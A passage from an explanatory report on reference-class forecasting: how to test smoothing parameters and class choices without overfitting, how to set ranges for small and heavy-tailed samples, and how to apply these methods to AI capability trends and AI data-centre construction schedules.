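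A fair test would set one project aside, search all 100 pairs again on the other seven, and use the best pair to forecast the eighth. It would repeat this for each project and test one-parameter smoothing the same way, with its ten values. It would also show whether the best pair is close to 0.1 and 0.7 each time. The test has to leave out whole projects, not single reports. The eight projects supplied 106 forecasts, but all the forecasts for one project are of the same final duration, so its other reports would reveal much of the answer. Applying 0.1 and 0.7, unchanged, to new projects would be an even better test.

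### Choosing the class after seeing the results

Forecasters often try several reference classes, even if they rarely try 100 smoothing values by hand. Choosing among the classes by their leave-one-out results can overfit, even when each test is run correctly.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this effect on simulated data with no real difference between groups. They simulated 40 patients in two groups, with 6,000 random gene measurements per patient, and trained a program to tell the groups apart. Because the measurements were random, the program's true error was 50%, the same as guessing. They tried many values of its tuning parameter, scored each on patients left out of the fitting, and kept the value with the lowest error. That lowest error averaged 37.8%, and it was below 30% in 18.5% of the simulated datasets.

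Varma and Simon explain the bias with a short formula. Suppose K options are equally good, and each has an even chance of scoring better than it deserves. If the scores are independent, the chance that the best of them is too good is

1 − (1/2)^K

This is 50% for one option, 94% for four and 99.9% for ten.

When a forecaster chooses among reference classes, the bias depends on the criterion used. Suppose a forecaster has four classes of five projects each, with no overlap and no real difference between them. Choosing the class with the best fit will tend to select the one whose projects happen to lie close together. The standard deviation of that class will typically be about 60% of the true value, so the forecast will look far more certain than it should.

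A forecaster who wants good news will keep the class with the smallest overruns. If the true typical multiplier is 1.35 and the standard deviation is 0.4 in logs, the lowest multiplier among the four classes will average about 1.12. The forecast for a 24-month plan then drops from 32 months to 27, even though every number in it is accurate.

Searching can also make the forecasts themselves worse. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tuned a classification program on 1,000 simulated datasets of 64 cases each. The score that guided the search improved at every step, but the average error on new cases fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the search had started fitting the settings to chance features of the sample.

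The simplest remedy is to fix the class before looking up any outcomes, as recommended earlier, so that there is only one class to score. But a forecaster who already knows which sites ran late may still be influenced by that when choosing the class. If the class later turns out to have a serious flaw, it is reasonable to change it as long as the forecast also gives the result from the original class.

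Nested testing allows a search but charges for it. It repeats the whole search inside every round of the test:

1. Hide the outcome of one past project.
2. Using only the other projects, compare the candidate definitions of the class with leave-one-out tests, and keep the best definition.
3. Fit the parameter to the hidden project's class under that definition, and forecast the hidden project.
4. Repeat for every past project, and average the errors from step 3.

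Only the errors from step 3 are a fair estimate. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a simulation study from chemistry, calls the errors from the inner comparison "untrustworthy". It also finds that leave-one-out, when used to choose a model, overfits more than leaving out several cases at a time. A forecaster with enough projects should therefore leave out groups in step 2.

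In Varma and Simon's simulation, nested testing estimated an error of 54.2% when the true error was 50%. A likely cause of the excess is that removing one patient from two equal groups leaves 19 in that patient's group and 20 in the other, which tilts the program slightly towards the wrong group. Similarly, leaving out the slowest of the five projects in the first example lowers the median of the rest. Varma and Simon attribute the excess to fitting on 39 patients instead of 40, but that can't be the reason, because the two groups didn't differ and an extra patient would have given the program nothing to learn. On data with a real difference between the groups, the nested estimate was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%.

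Five cases are too few for nested testing, because the outer round leaves four and the inner round fits on only three. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites research in which nested testing removed the inflation but gave more variable estimates, and *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) found that in small samples it produced unstable and overly wide ranges for the error. *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009) offers a method that needs less computation. It estimates the bias from the existing scores and adds it to the lowest error, which rises from 4.7% to 7.4% in one of the paper's examples. But the method still has to estimate the bias from the same few cases.

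The forecaster can get more test cases by testing a definition of similarity on every project on record, not only on the five that resemble the current project. This is possible because a definition such as "same country and same size of developer" gives each project its own class of similar projects. With 138 data centres, the forecaster can make 138 test forecasts. These show which definition works for data centres in general, but the forecaster has to assume that it also works for the current project.

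The last remedy is to report the forecast under every defensible class. Suppose experienced developers built the three fastest of the five sites and newcomers built the other two, and that the developer of the new 24-month project has built one small site before.

| Class | Projects | Median multiplier | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five sites | 5 | 1.30 | 31 months |
| Experienced developers | 3 | 1.20 | 29 months |
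| First-time developers | 2 | 1.95 | 47 months |
| Global value | many | 1.35 | 32 months |

The forecast depends mostly on whether the developer counts as a newcomer. The spread from 29 to 47 months shows how much the choice of class changes the forecast. It is not a probability range, because it does not include how far a single project may differ from its class. The value of 1.95 is the average of only two projects, so partial pooling would move it much closer to the other values.

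### The range to report

A forecast from a small class needs a range that covers two kinds of error: the new project will differ from the class average, and the class average is itself uncertain. The standard formula is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the n past projects. Inside the square root, the 1 stands for the new project's own deviation and the 1/n for the error in the mean. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with wider tails that allows for the error in s. With n = 5, t is 2.78 for a 95% range and the square root is 1.095, so the range extends 3.04 standard deviations either side of the mean. If the forecaster knew the true mean and spread, 1.96 would be enough.

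| Projects in the class | Standard deviations either side, 80% range | Standard deviations either side, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.77 | 15.56 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 4.97 |
| 5 | 1.68 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 2.37 |
| 20 | 1.36 | 2.14 |
| Mean and spread known | 1.28 | 1.96 |

A forecaster who sets a range of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean from five cases will capture the new project about 85% of the time, not 95%. With 20 cases, the correct range is only 9% wider than the one 1.96 gives.

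The multipliers for the five projects in the example have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.52, so the 95% range runs from −0.09 to 3.09. A project's duration can't be negative, which is one more reason to work in logs. The logs of the multipliers have a mean of 0.364 and a standard deviation of 0.308. Converting back gives a centre of 1.44 and a 95% range of 0.56 to 3.67. For a 24-month plan, the 95% range is 14 to 88 months and the 80% range is 21 to 58 months.

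The wide range accurately reflects how little can be learned from five projects. It is still too narrow if the forecaster picked the class because it fit well, since s is then too small. The formula also doesn't account for shared causes of delay, such as a transformer shortage.

### When overruns have a heavy tail

The formula also assumes that the logs follow a bell curve, but very large overruns are more common than this assumption implies. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares budgets with final costs for 4,677 information technology projects. The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated. The mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8, with a standard deviation of 8.5, and the highest was 280, for a project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. Applying the bell-curve formula to the raw ratios would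 give a 95% range from −15 to 18 times the budget.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that ratios above 2 follow a power law. The probability density falls in proportion to the ratio raised to the power −2.3, so the chance of exceeding a given ratio falls in proportion to that ratio raised to the power −1.3. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, about 41% cost more than four times and 5% more than twenty times. When the exponent of the density is below 3, the variance is infinite, so the standard deviation of a sample does not converge and tends to grow as projects are added. But the exponent depends on where the tail begins. It was 3.2 when fitted to every project that went over budget, which would give a finite variance, but a power law fit the data above a ratio of 2 more closely.

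Small classes usually contain no projects from the tail. *Author's clarification* (2023), a later note to the paper, puts the number of projects above a ratio of 2 at 495, about 11% of the total. A random class of five therefore has a 57% chance of containing none of them, in which case the forecaster would see a small s and report a narrow range. The full data are probably too favourable as well, because they exclude cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to share their records.

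Schedule overruns are less extreme. For the 962 projects with schedule data, the exponent was 3.3, just above the threshold of 3 for finite variance. The tail begins at 1.08 times the planned duration, and by this fit about 3% of the projects beyond that point take more than five times as long as planned.

Taking logs solves part of the problem, because the log of a quantity that follows a power law always has a finite variance. But the upper end of the range will still be too low. With the schedule exponent, and with the mean and spread of the logs known exactly, the bell curve puts the top of the 95% range for late projects at 3.9 times the plan, when it should be 5.4. The chance of exceeding 3.9 is about 5%, twice the 2.5% that the formula implies, and the mismatch is worse at higher ratios. A ratio that should be exceeded once in 1,000 late projects under the bell curve is actually exceeded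 about 17 times.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend reporting medians and quartiles. Quartiles from a class of five are very rough, but the largest and smallest values can be used to state probabilities that hold for any shape of tail. If the new project is comparable to n past ones, and nobody picked those for their outcomes, the chance that it will turn out worse than all of them is 1/(n + 1). For the 24-month plan, the five multipliers give a range of 26 to 58 months, with one chance in six of taking longer and one in six of finishing sooner. Reducing the chance of overrunning the range to 2.5% would require 39 past projects. The ranking of past projects can't be used to estimate how large that overrun might be.

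## Applying the method to AI capability milestones

Forecasters can apply a multiplier to a data centre's planned duration, but nobody has a schedule for building an AI that can do any job or prove a famous theorem. For such milestones, they mostly use two other formulas. If the milestone is a single breakthrough, they estimate its chance of happening each year, which requires a first-trial probability. If AI systems are approaching it along a measurable scale, they extend the trend, which requires a growth rate. They can set either parameter from similar cases or from all recorded cases.

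### The first-trial probability of general AI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) forecast when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how capable AI was at the time. The simplest version of his method uses only the date research began, the fact that it has not succeeded yet, and how long comparable efforts have taken.

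Davidson treated each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. His starting point was Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success after N failures at 1/(N + 2). He replaced the 2 with a number that the forecaster can choose:

chance of success next year = 1 / (N + X)

Before any failures, N is zero, so the probability of success on the first trial is 1/X. The 1 in the numerator is a "virtual success", an imaginary observation that keeps the probability from starting at zero.

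Davidson dated the field to 1956 and so counted 64 failed years by the end of 2020. The chance that 2021 fails too is (X + 63)/(X + 64), the chance for 2022 is (X + 64)/(X + 65), and so on. When the forecaster multiplies 16 of these together almost everything cancels, leaving (X + 63)/(X + 79). The chance of success between 2021 and 2036 is therefore

16 / (X + 79)

| X | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in 2021–2036 |
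|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 20% |
| 100 | 1/100 | 9% |
| 300 | 1/300 | 4% |
| 1000 | 1/1000 | 1.5% |

Laplace's value, X = 2, implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson thought this was far too optimistic. He preferred values of X between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central choice.

The chance that an effort is still unfinished after k years is (X − 1)/(X + k − 1). This equals one half when k is X − 1, so X is the median waiting time in years plus one. A forecaster can therefore estimate X from how long a class of similar efforts took.

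Measuring X in years also removes an ambiguity in Laplace's rule. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 67%, while the other treats each year as a trial and gets 52%. With a median wait of 300 years, the length of a trial hardly matters, because a forecaster who switches from years to months also changes X from 300 to 3,600, and the forecast for 2036 stays at 4%.

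### Where X comes from

The median should also include efforts that have not succeeded. If five research efforts succeeded after 20, 40, 75, 90 and 120 years, their median is 75, so X is 76 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 10%. Adding four similar efforts that have gone 130 years without success raises the median to 120, so X becomes 121 and the chance falls to 8%. The forecaster can't rank an effort that is only 30 years old this way, because it might still succeed early. But the formula gives the chance that such an effort would not have succeeded by now, (X − 1)/(X + 29), and the forecaster can choose the X that makes the whole record of successful and unfinished efforts most probable.

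Davidson used four classes:

| Class | First-trial probability | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Above 1/3000, with a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50 | Most |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
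| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the class he trusted most, Davidson listed 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. Without adjustment, that median gives an X of 76. But all 11 had succeeded, so he used a conservative estimate of 1/300, or an X of 300, to try to account for failures missing from the list. Raising X from 76 to 300 cuts the forecast from 10% to 4%, so the guess about missing failures affects the forecast more than the examples do.

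The conjectures have the best data, from the research group AI Impacts, but they also need an adjustment that Davidson doesn't seem to have made. 1/170 is the yearly chance of solving an unsolved conjecture in general, including old ones, whereas in his formula the chance is highest in the first year and then falls. If the chance stayed at 1/170, half of all conjectures would be solved within about 118 years. To get that median from his formula, X has to be 119 rather than 170.

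Davidson called each argument fairly weak, said he had picked the classes partly because he could get numbers out of them, and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. Dividing his central X by three gives a forecast of 9%, and multiplying it by three gives 1.6%. His reviewers proposed other classes, including "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality and cheap gold from lead, which would presumably give a much larger X. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's method, also concludes that the choice of classes greatly affects the result.

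The reference class also helps set a second parameter, the number of virtual successes, v. After N failures, the yearly chance of success is 1/(X + N/v). Davidson credits Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser with connecting v to reference classes: v should be high if the members of the class are about equally hard, and low if their difficulty varies a lot. In a very mixed class, a long run of failures is strong evidence that this project is one of the hard ones. With X at 100, 50 failures lower the yearly chance to 1/105 if v is 10, 1/150 if v is 1, and 1/600 if v is 0.1. The corresponding forecasts for 2036 are 14%, 9% and 2%. Davidson kept v between 0.5 and 1, and noted that v matters less when X is large.

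Davidson's central estimate also depended on what he counted. It was 4% using calendar years, 8% using growth in total research effort, and 15% using growth in computing power. The last two were higher because he expected research effort and computing power to grow quickly. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

The formula's most serious limitation now is that it doesn't account for AI progress. A year without AGI lowers the forecast by the same amount whether AI improved a great deal that year or not at all. Davidson listed this as a weakness in 2021, when he thought it made his near-term estimates too high because AI was still so far from AGI. By late 2026, it probably makes them too low.

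### A test on 206 conjectures

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but the formula also applies to problems that people solve one at a time. Sempere (2022), in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, collected 206 open conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics and recorded the year each was proposed. He applied Laplace's rule with X = 2, which gives a conjecture that has been open for 50 years a 1/52 chance of being resolved in the next year.

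| Period from 2022 | Solutions predicted (90% range) |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 to 16 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 |
| 10 years | 23 to 40 |

If the count came out differently, Sempere planned to adjust the rule with pseudo-counts, which are imaginary extra failures or successes. Extra failures raise X, and extra successes raise the numerator above 1. He would look for the number of pseudo-counts that reproduced the three-year result, then check whether that number also predicted the later results.

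The predictions are about what the rule gives for 206 conjectures that are each 52 years old. Suppose mathematicians solved only five in three years. X would have to rise from 2 to about 70, and the predicted number solved in ten years would drop from 33 to 16. Five of those 16 would already have been used in the fit, so the fair test is whether mathematicians solve about 11 more in the remaining seven years. If they instead solved 30 in the first three years, no positive X would be small enough to fit, and the rule's numerator would have to rise to about 3.

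One commenter objected that solutions are correlated. If mathematics as a whole speeds up or slows down, that affects every conjecture, so the experiment is closer to one observation than to 206. This makes the predicted ranges too narrow. If general conditions could halve or double the rate, a count of 5 or 22 would be unremarkable, though both fall outside the predicted range of 6 to 16. The commenter also pointed out that past conjectures are a natural reference class here, whereas forecasters usually turn to Laplace's rule when they have no reference class.

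The three-year check was due in November 2025. Sempere also suggested a check that could be done immediately, by taking Wikipedia's list as it stood in 2015, fitting the pseudo-counts to the problems solved by 2018, and testing them against those solved by 2022. No result from either check has appeared.

### When AI starts solving the problems

Even a good fit to those years might now be useless, because AI has begun to solve mathematics problems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) puts the number of problems given to the model at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved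 or made progress on about 9% of them in one release. Sempere's prediction is equivalent to 3% to 8% of his conjectures being solved over three years. The lists differ, since his conjectures all had a substantial Wikipedia entry, and the model's results include partial progress, but its pace was still much faster than the one he predicted.

Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946 concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By the start of 2026 it had stood for 79 years, and Laplace's rule put the chance of a disproof that year at 1/81. An OpenAI model disproved it in May, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). One such event proves little about a 1% forecast. But the forecast was based on 79 years of failures by human mathematicians, which are much weaker evidence of how a new AI model will do.

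Davidson's method handles this with an input he called the regime start-time, the date before which failures provide almost no evidence. If the regime for AI mathematics began in 2025 or 2026, N returns to nearly zero and the first-trial probability determines the forecast, but the old reference class can no longer supply that probability. OpenAI's results provide a rough substitute. If a trial is one attempt by one model, the chance of success on the first trial was at most about 1 in 11 for problems like those. For the 3,600 or so problems the model did not solve, the chance on a second attempt is presumably much lower because the easy ones have been removed, so v should be low.

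The break also makes the remaining part of Sempere's test hard to interpret. Most of the three-year window came before AI systems could solve problems of this kind, while the five-year window, which closes in November 2027, will include about two years in which they can. If the pseudo-counts fitted to the first window fail on the second, the cause may be this new capability rather than a flaw in the rule. The correlation objection applies here in an extreme form, because one cause simultaneously raised many conjectures' chances of being solved.

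In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looks for changes in the pace of public discoveries around January 2026. According to Human Progress' *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply*, by August METR had seen a sharp speed-up in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, a moderate one in mathematics, and no dramatic one in optimisation, such as faster algorithms. Past algorithm improvements may therefore have remained a usable reference class for longer than past conjectures. However, METR counted only public discoveries and finished before OpenAI released its manuscripts.

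### Growth rates by domain

For milestones on a measurable scale, the most widely used growth rate is METR's. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human professional, that an AI model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate,

months to milestone = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

The doubling time is the tuning parameter. METR first estimated it from software and research tasks, then extended the method to nine other benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

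| Domain | Doubling time | Time to a tenfold longer horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests (Mock AIME) | About 3 months | 10 months |
| Software and research, from 2024 | About 4 months | 13 months |
| Software and research, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 23 months |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | About 20 months | 66 months |

Science questions and competitive programming had doubling times between 2 and 6 months, like the other software and reasoning benchmarks. A pooled rate of about 4 months would be a fair guess for most of these domains. But using it for self-driving would give a forecast of a tenfold improvement in 13 months, when the domain's own trend implies five and a half years. With a gap that large, even a rough estimate from the domain itself is better than the pooled one.

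In computer use, a model operates websites and programs through their ordinary interfaces. Horizons in this domain were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they grew at a similar rate. METR was especially unsure about this domain because it had little data. A forecaster could sensibly use the pool's growth rate, or blend it with the domain's own rate by partial pooling, while keeping the domain's own starting level. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at 4 months per doubling, computer use would be about two years behind, which agrees with METR's estimate. Using the pool's starting level as well would put the milestone about two years too early.

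Each rate is based on a small number of models, because each trend uses only models that set a new record. METR's text doesn't give the number for each domain. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on a later update, notes that METR's first estimate of a faster rate for 2024 was based on six models.

Some of the differences between domains also come from measurement. Where METR had only overall scores, not results for individual tasks, it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When it tested this approach on mathematics contests, science questions and competitive programming, it found faster growth each time than with the detailed data. METR also warns that people may build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would make the pooled rate too fast for work such as nursing or management.

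The doubling time is less sensitive to other errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time is 4 months, an error of that size in the current horizon alone shifts a forecast by nearly five months.

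But doubling a time horizon may be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted held-out results better than the standard ones. A doubling time fitted to horizons in the 2-to-30-minute range would be too short for longer horizons, even within the same domain.

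### Choosing the period

Each of these rates also depends on which years are included in the fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-measures the models on a larger set of tasks, still gives a doubling time of 196 days (about 6.4 months) for the period since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* takes a recent rate of tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, from the same update. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes in late 2025. Growing from there to a 40-hour horizon would take 25 months at the long-run rate and 14 months at the recent one.

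CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares four models released after METR's original analysis with the long-run trend of doubling every 7 months. All four reached their task lengths 1 to 3 months early, so their horizons were about 10 to 35% longer than predicted. The sample is small and the misses are modest, but they are all in the same direction, as they would be if the long-run rate were out of date.

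Forecasters can easily find a break in a trend where none exists. As a commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* observes, a line with a bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addressed this by scoring each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to data on models released up to a certain date, forecast the results for later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Their main score was the forecast error over the next six months.

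Two of the curves amount to a global fit and a class fit. The global fit is a single straight line through all models since 2023. The class fit has separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models. Epoch compared them on four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch's capabilities index combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The separate lines forecast best overall on the first three measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others, while the single line forecast best on WeirdML.

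This is the best evidence that fitting a growth rate to a class can help with AI forecasts, but several things weaken it. Epoch chose the two classes when the speed-up was already visible, and a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have known that reasoning models would need a separate trend line. Several curves that bend upwards also did well on individual measures, so some of the gain may come from allowing any acceleration. Epoch's text gives rankings without error sizes. The timing is also slightly off, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the break in its index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

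In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break in Epoch's index reflected a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models then led the field, and that Anthropic's models showed no speed-up until late 2025. On this account, each company's rate of progress about doubled once. If this is right, a forecaster in 2025 who applied the industry's new rate to Anthropic would have expected too much at first, and one who used Anthropic's own record would have missed the change when it came. The pooled trend was an early sign of the change that reached Anthropic a year later.

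The estimated size of that second break depends on which models go into the fit. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on Anthropic's own index (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) allowed for a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted well. A jump raises the current level without making future progress faster, so treating it as part of the trend would make the forecast date of every later milestone earlier.

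The choice of period matters even more for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's internal record of this loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of those data, fits two lines to 13 models released since 2022. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

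| Period used | Fall in loss per year | Time for a further fall of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 27 months |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 4 months |
| Whole record, end to end | About 0.05 | About a year |

Whether to use the recent rate or the whole-record average depends on why the rate changed. gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed progress then arrived all at once. In that case, the rate since February reflects catching up, and the whole-record average is probably the better guide to the next few years. If the rate changed because AI is helping with research, even the recent rate could be too slow. There are too few models after the break to tell which explanation is right.

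A forecaster also can't assume the break appears in other measures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch's index nor a second capability index, MCI, shows a matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. Loss also doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecaster using a rate fitted to loss would have predicted no difference between them.

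### Held-out tests on benchmark scores

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) also tested whether pooled data can predict individual benchmark scores. The researchers ran 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions and forecast each model's score on the next period's questions. Using a model's latest score as the forecast, instead of the average of all its earlier scores, cut the average error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it cut the error by 45.1%.

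Repeating the latest score is equivalent to setting the smoothing parameter b to 1. Exponential smoothing did even better on the monthly data, so a value below 1 must have helped. This supports giving recent evidence more weight than a plain average does. But the experiment used the same models throughout while the questions got newer, so it tested drift in the questions, not growth in AI capabilities.

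Repeating the latest value is also hard to beat as a forecast when the system itself is changing. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) scores forecasts of how AI training and search runs will turn out, where zero means a forecast did as well as repeating the last value and a positive score means it did better. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged −0.11, Claude Opus 5 averaged −0.05, and LC-PFN, a model designed to extend learning curves, averaged −0.08. None of these averages differs clearly from zero, but results varied widely between sources of runs. On one source, Gome, the two language models scored 0.41 to 0.44, while on two others both did clearly worse than repeating the last value.

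That pattern suggests choosing the forecasting method separately for each kind of run. However, the Gome result is less useful than it looks, because its time scale is known only after a run has finished. Details about a run didn't help much either. When the researchers swapped a run's configuration for one from a different task, the forecasts didn't get measurably worse.

Forecasters have even less data when a benchmark has no scores yet. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), language models predicted scores from written descriptions of the tests. GPT-5 was the most accurate, with an average error of 14.7 points for 2023–2024 and 14.8 for 2025, which included material from after its training data ended. The similar errors make it unlikely that GPT-5 was just reproducing published results. Matching benchmarks by the similarity of their descriptions missed some of the information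 that helped prediction. Similarly, in the electronics test, the nearest products were only slightly better guides than random ones.

No published study has compared a class fit with a global fit on AI milestones. Epoch's comparison comes closest, but its classes are two types of model, and it forecast scores rather than milestone dates. METR's domain data would allow a direct test. A researcher could withhold the data after a certain date and estimate each domain's growth rate from its own record, from the other domains pooled, and from a blend of the two. The researcher could then compare how far each estimate missed the dates when models reached a given task length. The domain's own rate would almost certainly be most accurate for self-driving, but the pooled rate might well do better for the software and reasoning benchmarks, whose rates are close together and rest on few models.

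## Applying the method to AI deployment milestones

Deployment milestones suit the method better than capability milestones because the projects behind them have plans. A company that builds a data centre or opens a robotaxi service usually names a date first, so a forecaster can calculate a duration multiplier. Outsiders can also often watch the work by satellite. Companies also repeat similar projects. The Abilene campus, for example, has eight buildings of the same capacity, built one pair after another.

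Published baselines are scarce for data centres. American power plants have had a monthly federal record of their planned and actual dates since 2015, but SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* points out that data centres have nothing similar. Latitude Media reports that the developer QTS publishes the status of its projects, while Stargate (OpenAI's building programme with Oracle and SoftBank), Amazon, Meta and the developer Vantage don't share their timelines.

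Without a baseline date, it is hard to check whether a project finished on time. Microsoft's first data centre in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, was fully operational in June 2026, and Microsoft (2026) describes it as completed ahead of schedule. It was slightly late against the "early 2026" date given in Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* in September 2025. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* quotes an older plan, from March 2025, to complete the southern buildings by late 2026. The first building was finished well before that date, but the plan covered two buildings, and Epoch expects the second in February 2027.

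### Forecasting a 1,400-megawatt campus

The project to forecast is a Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Vantage is building for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, land clearing began on 1 August 2025, and the campus's ten buildings will have 1,400 megawatts of IT power, the electricity available to the computing hardware. State filings give a construction completion date for each building, the latest of which is 11 May 2028. Epoch adds six months for installing and testing equipment, which puts full capacity in November 2028. The planned duration is therefore 39.3 months.

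Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) provides reference cases that were listed before their outcomes were known. In November 2025 it named five campuses that would probably pass one gigawatt of total power in 2026, with a month for each, and gave a date for the first phase in Wisconsin. Crusoe (2025), which is developing the Abilene site, had published its own dates for two phases there, so the table uses those. If a promise gives only a period, the table uses the end of that period as the deadline and treats "early 2026" as March.

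| Project | Start | Deadline | Outcome | Planned months | Actual months | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, buildings 1–2 | June 2024 | June 2025 | September 2025 | 13.0 | 16.0 | 1.23 |
| Abilene, buildings 3–8 | March 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 (estimate) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 1.25 |
| Colossus 2, to 1 GW | February 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 12.0 | 15.5 | 1.29 |
| New Carlisle, to 1 GW | February 2024 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 1.07 |
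| Wisconsin, building 1 | July 2023 | March 2026 | April 2026 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 1.02 |
| Prometheus, to 1 GW | April 2022 | May 2026 | Unfinished | 49.5 | Over 55 | Above 1.1 |
| Fayetteville, to 1 GW | April 2023 | March 2026 | Not on current plans | 35.7 | | |

Epoch's forecasts were for total power, which includes cooling, but its site pages record IT power, so the outcomes had to be converted. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for very large companies such as Amazon and 1.4 for most others. One gigawatt of total power therefore corresponds to about 833 megawatts of IT power for the first group and 714 for the second. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* shows IT power at that Indiana site rising from 626 to 910 megawatts in March 2026, and Cleanview also dates the site's first gigawatt to that month. Epoch AI's *Colossus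 2* shows the Memphis site, which xAI had projected to build in 12 months, rising from 490 to 946 megawatts in June.

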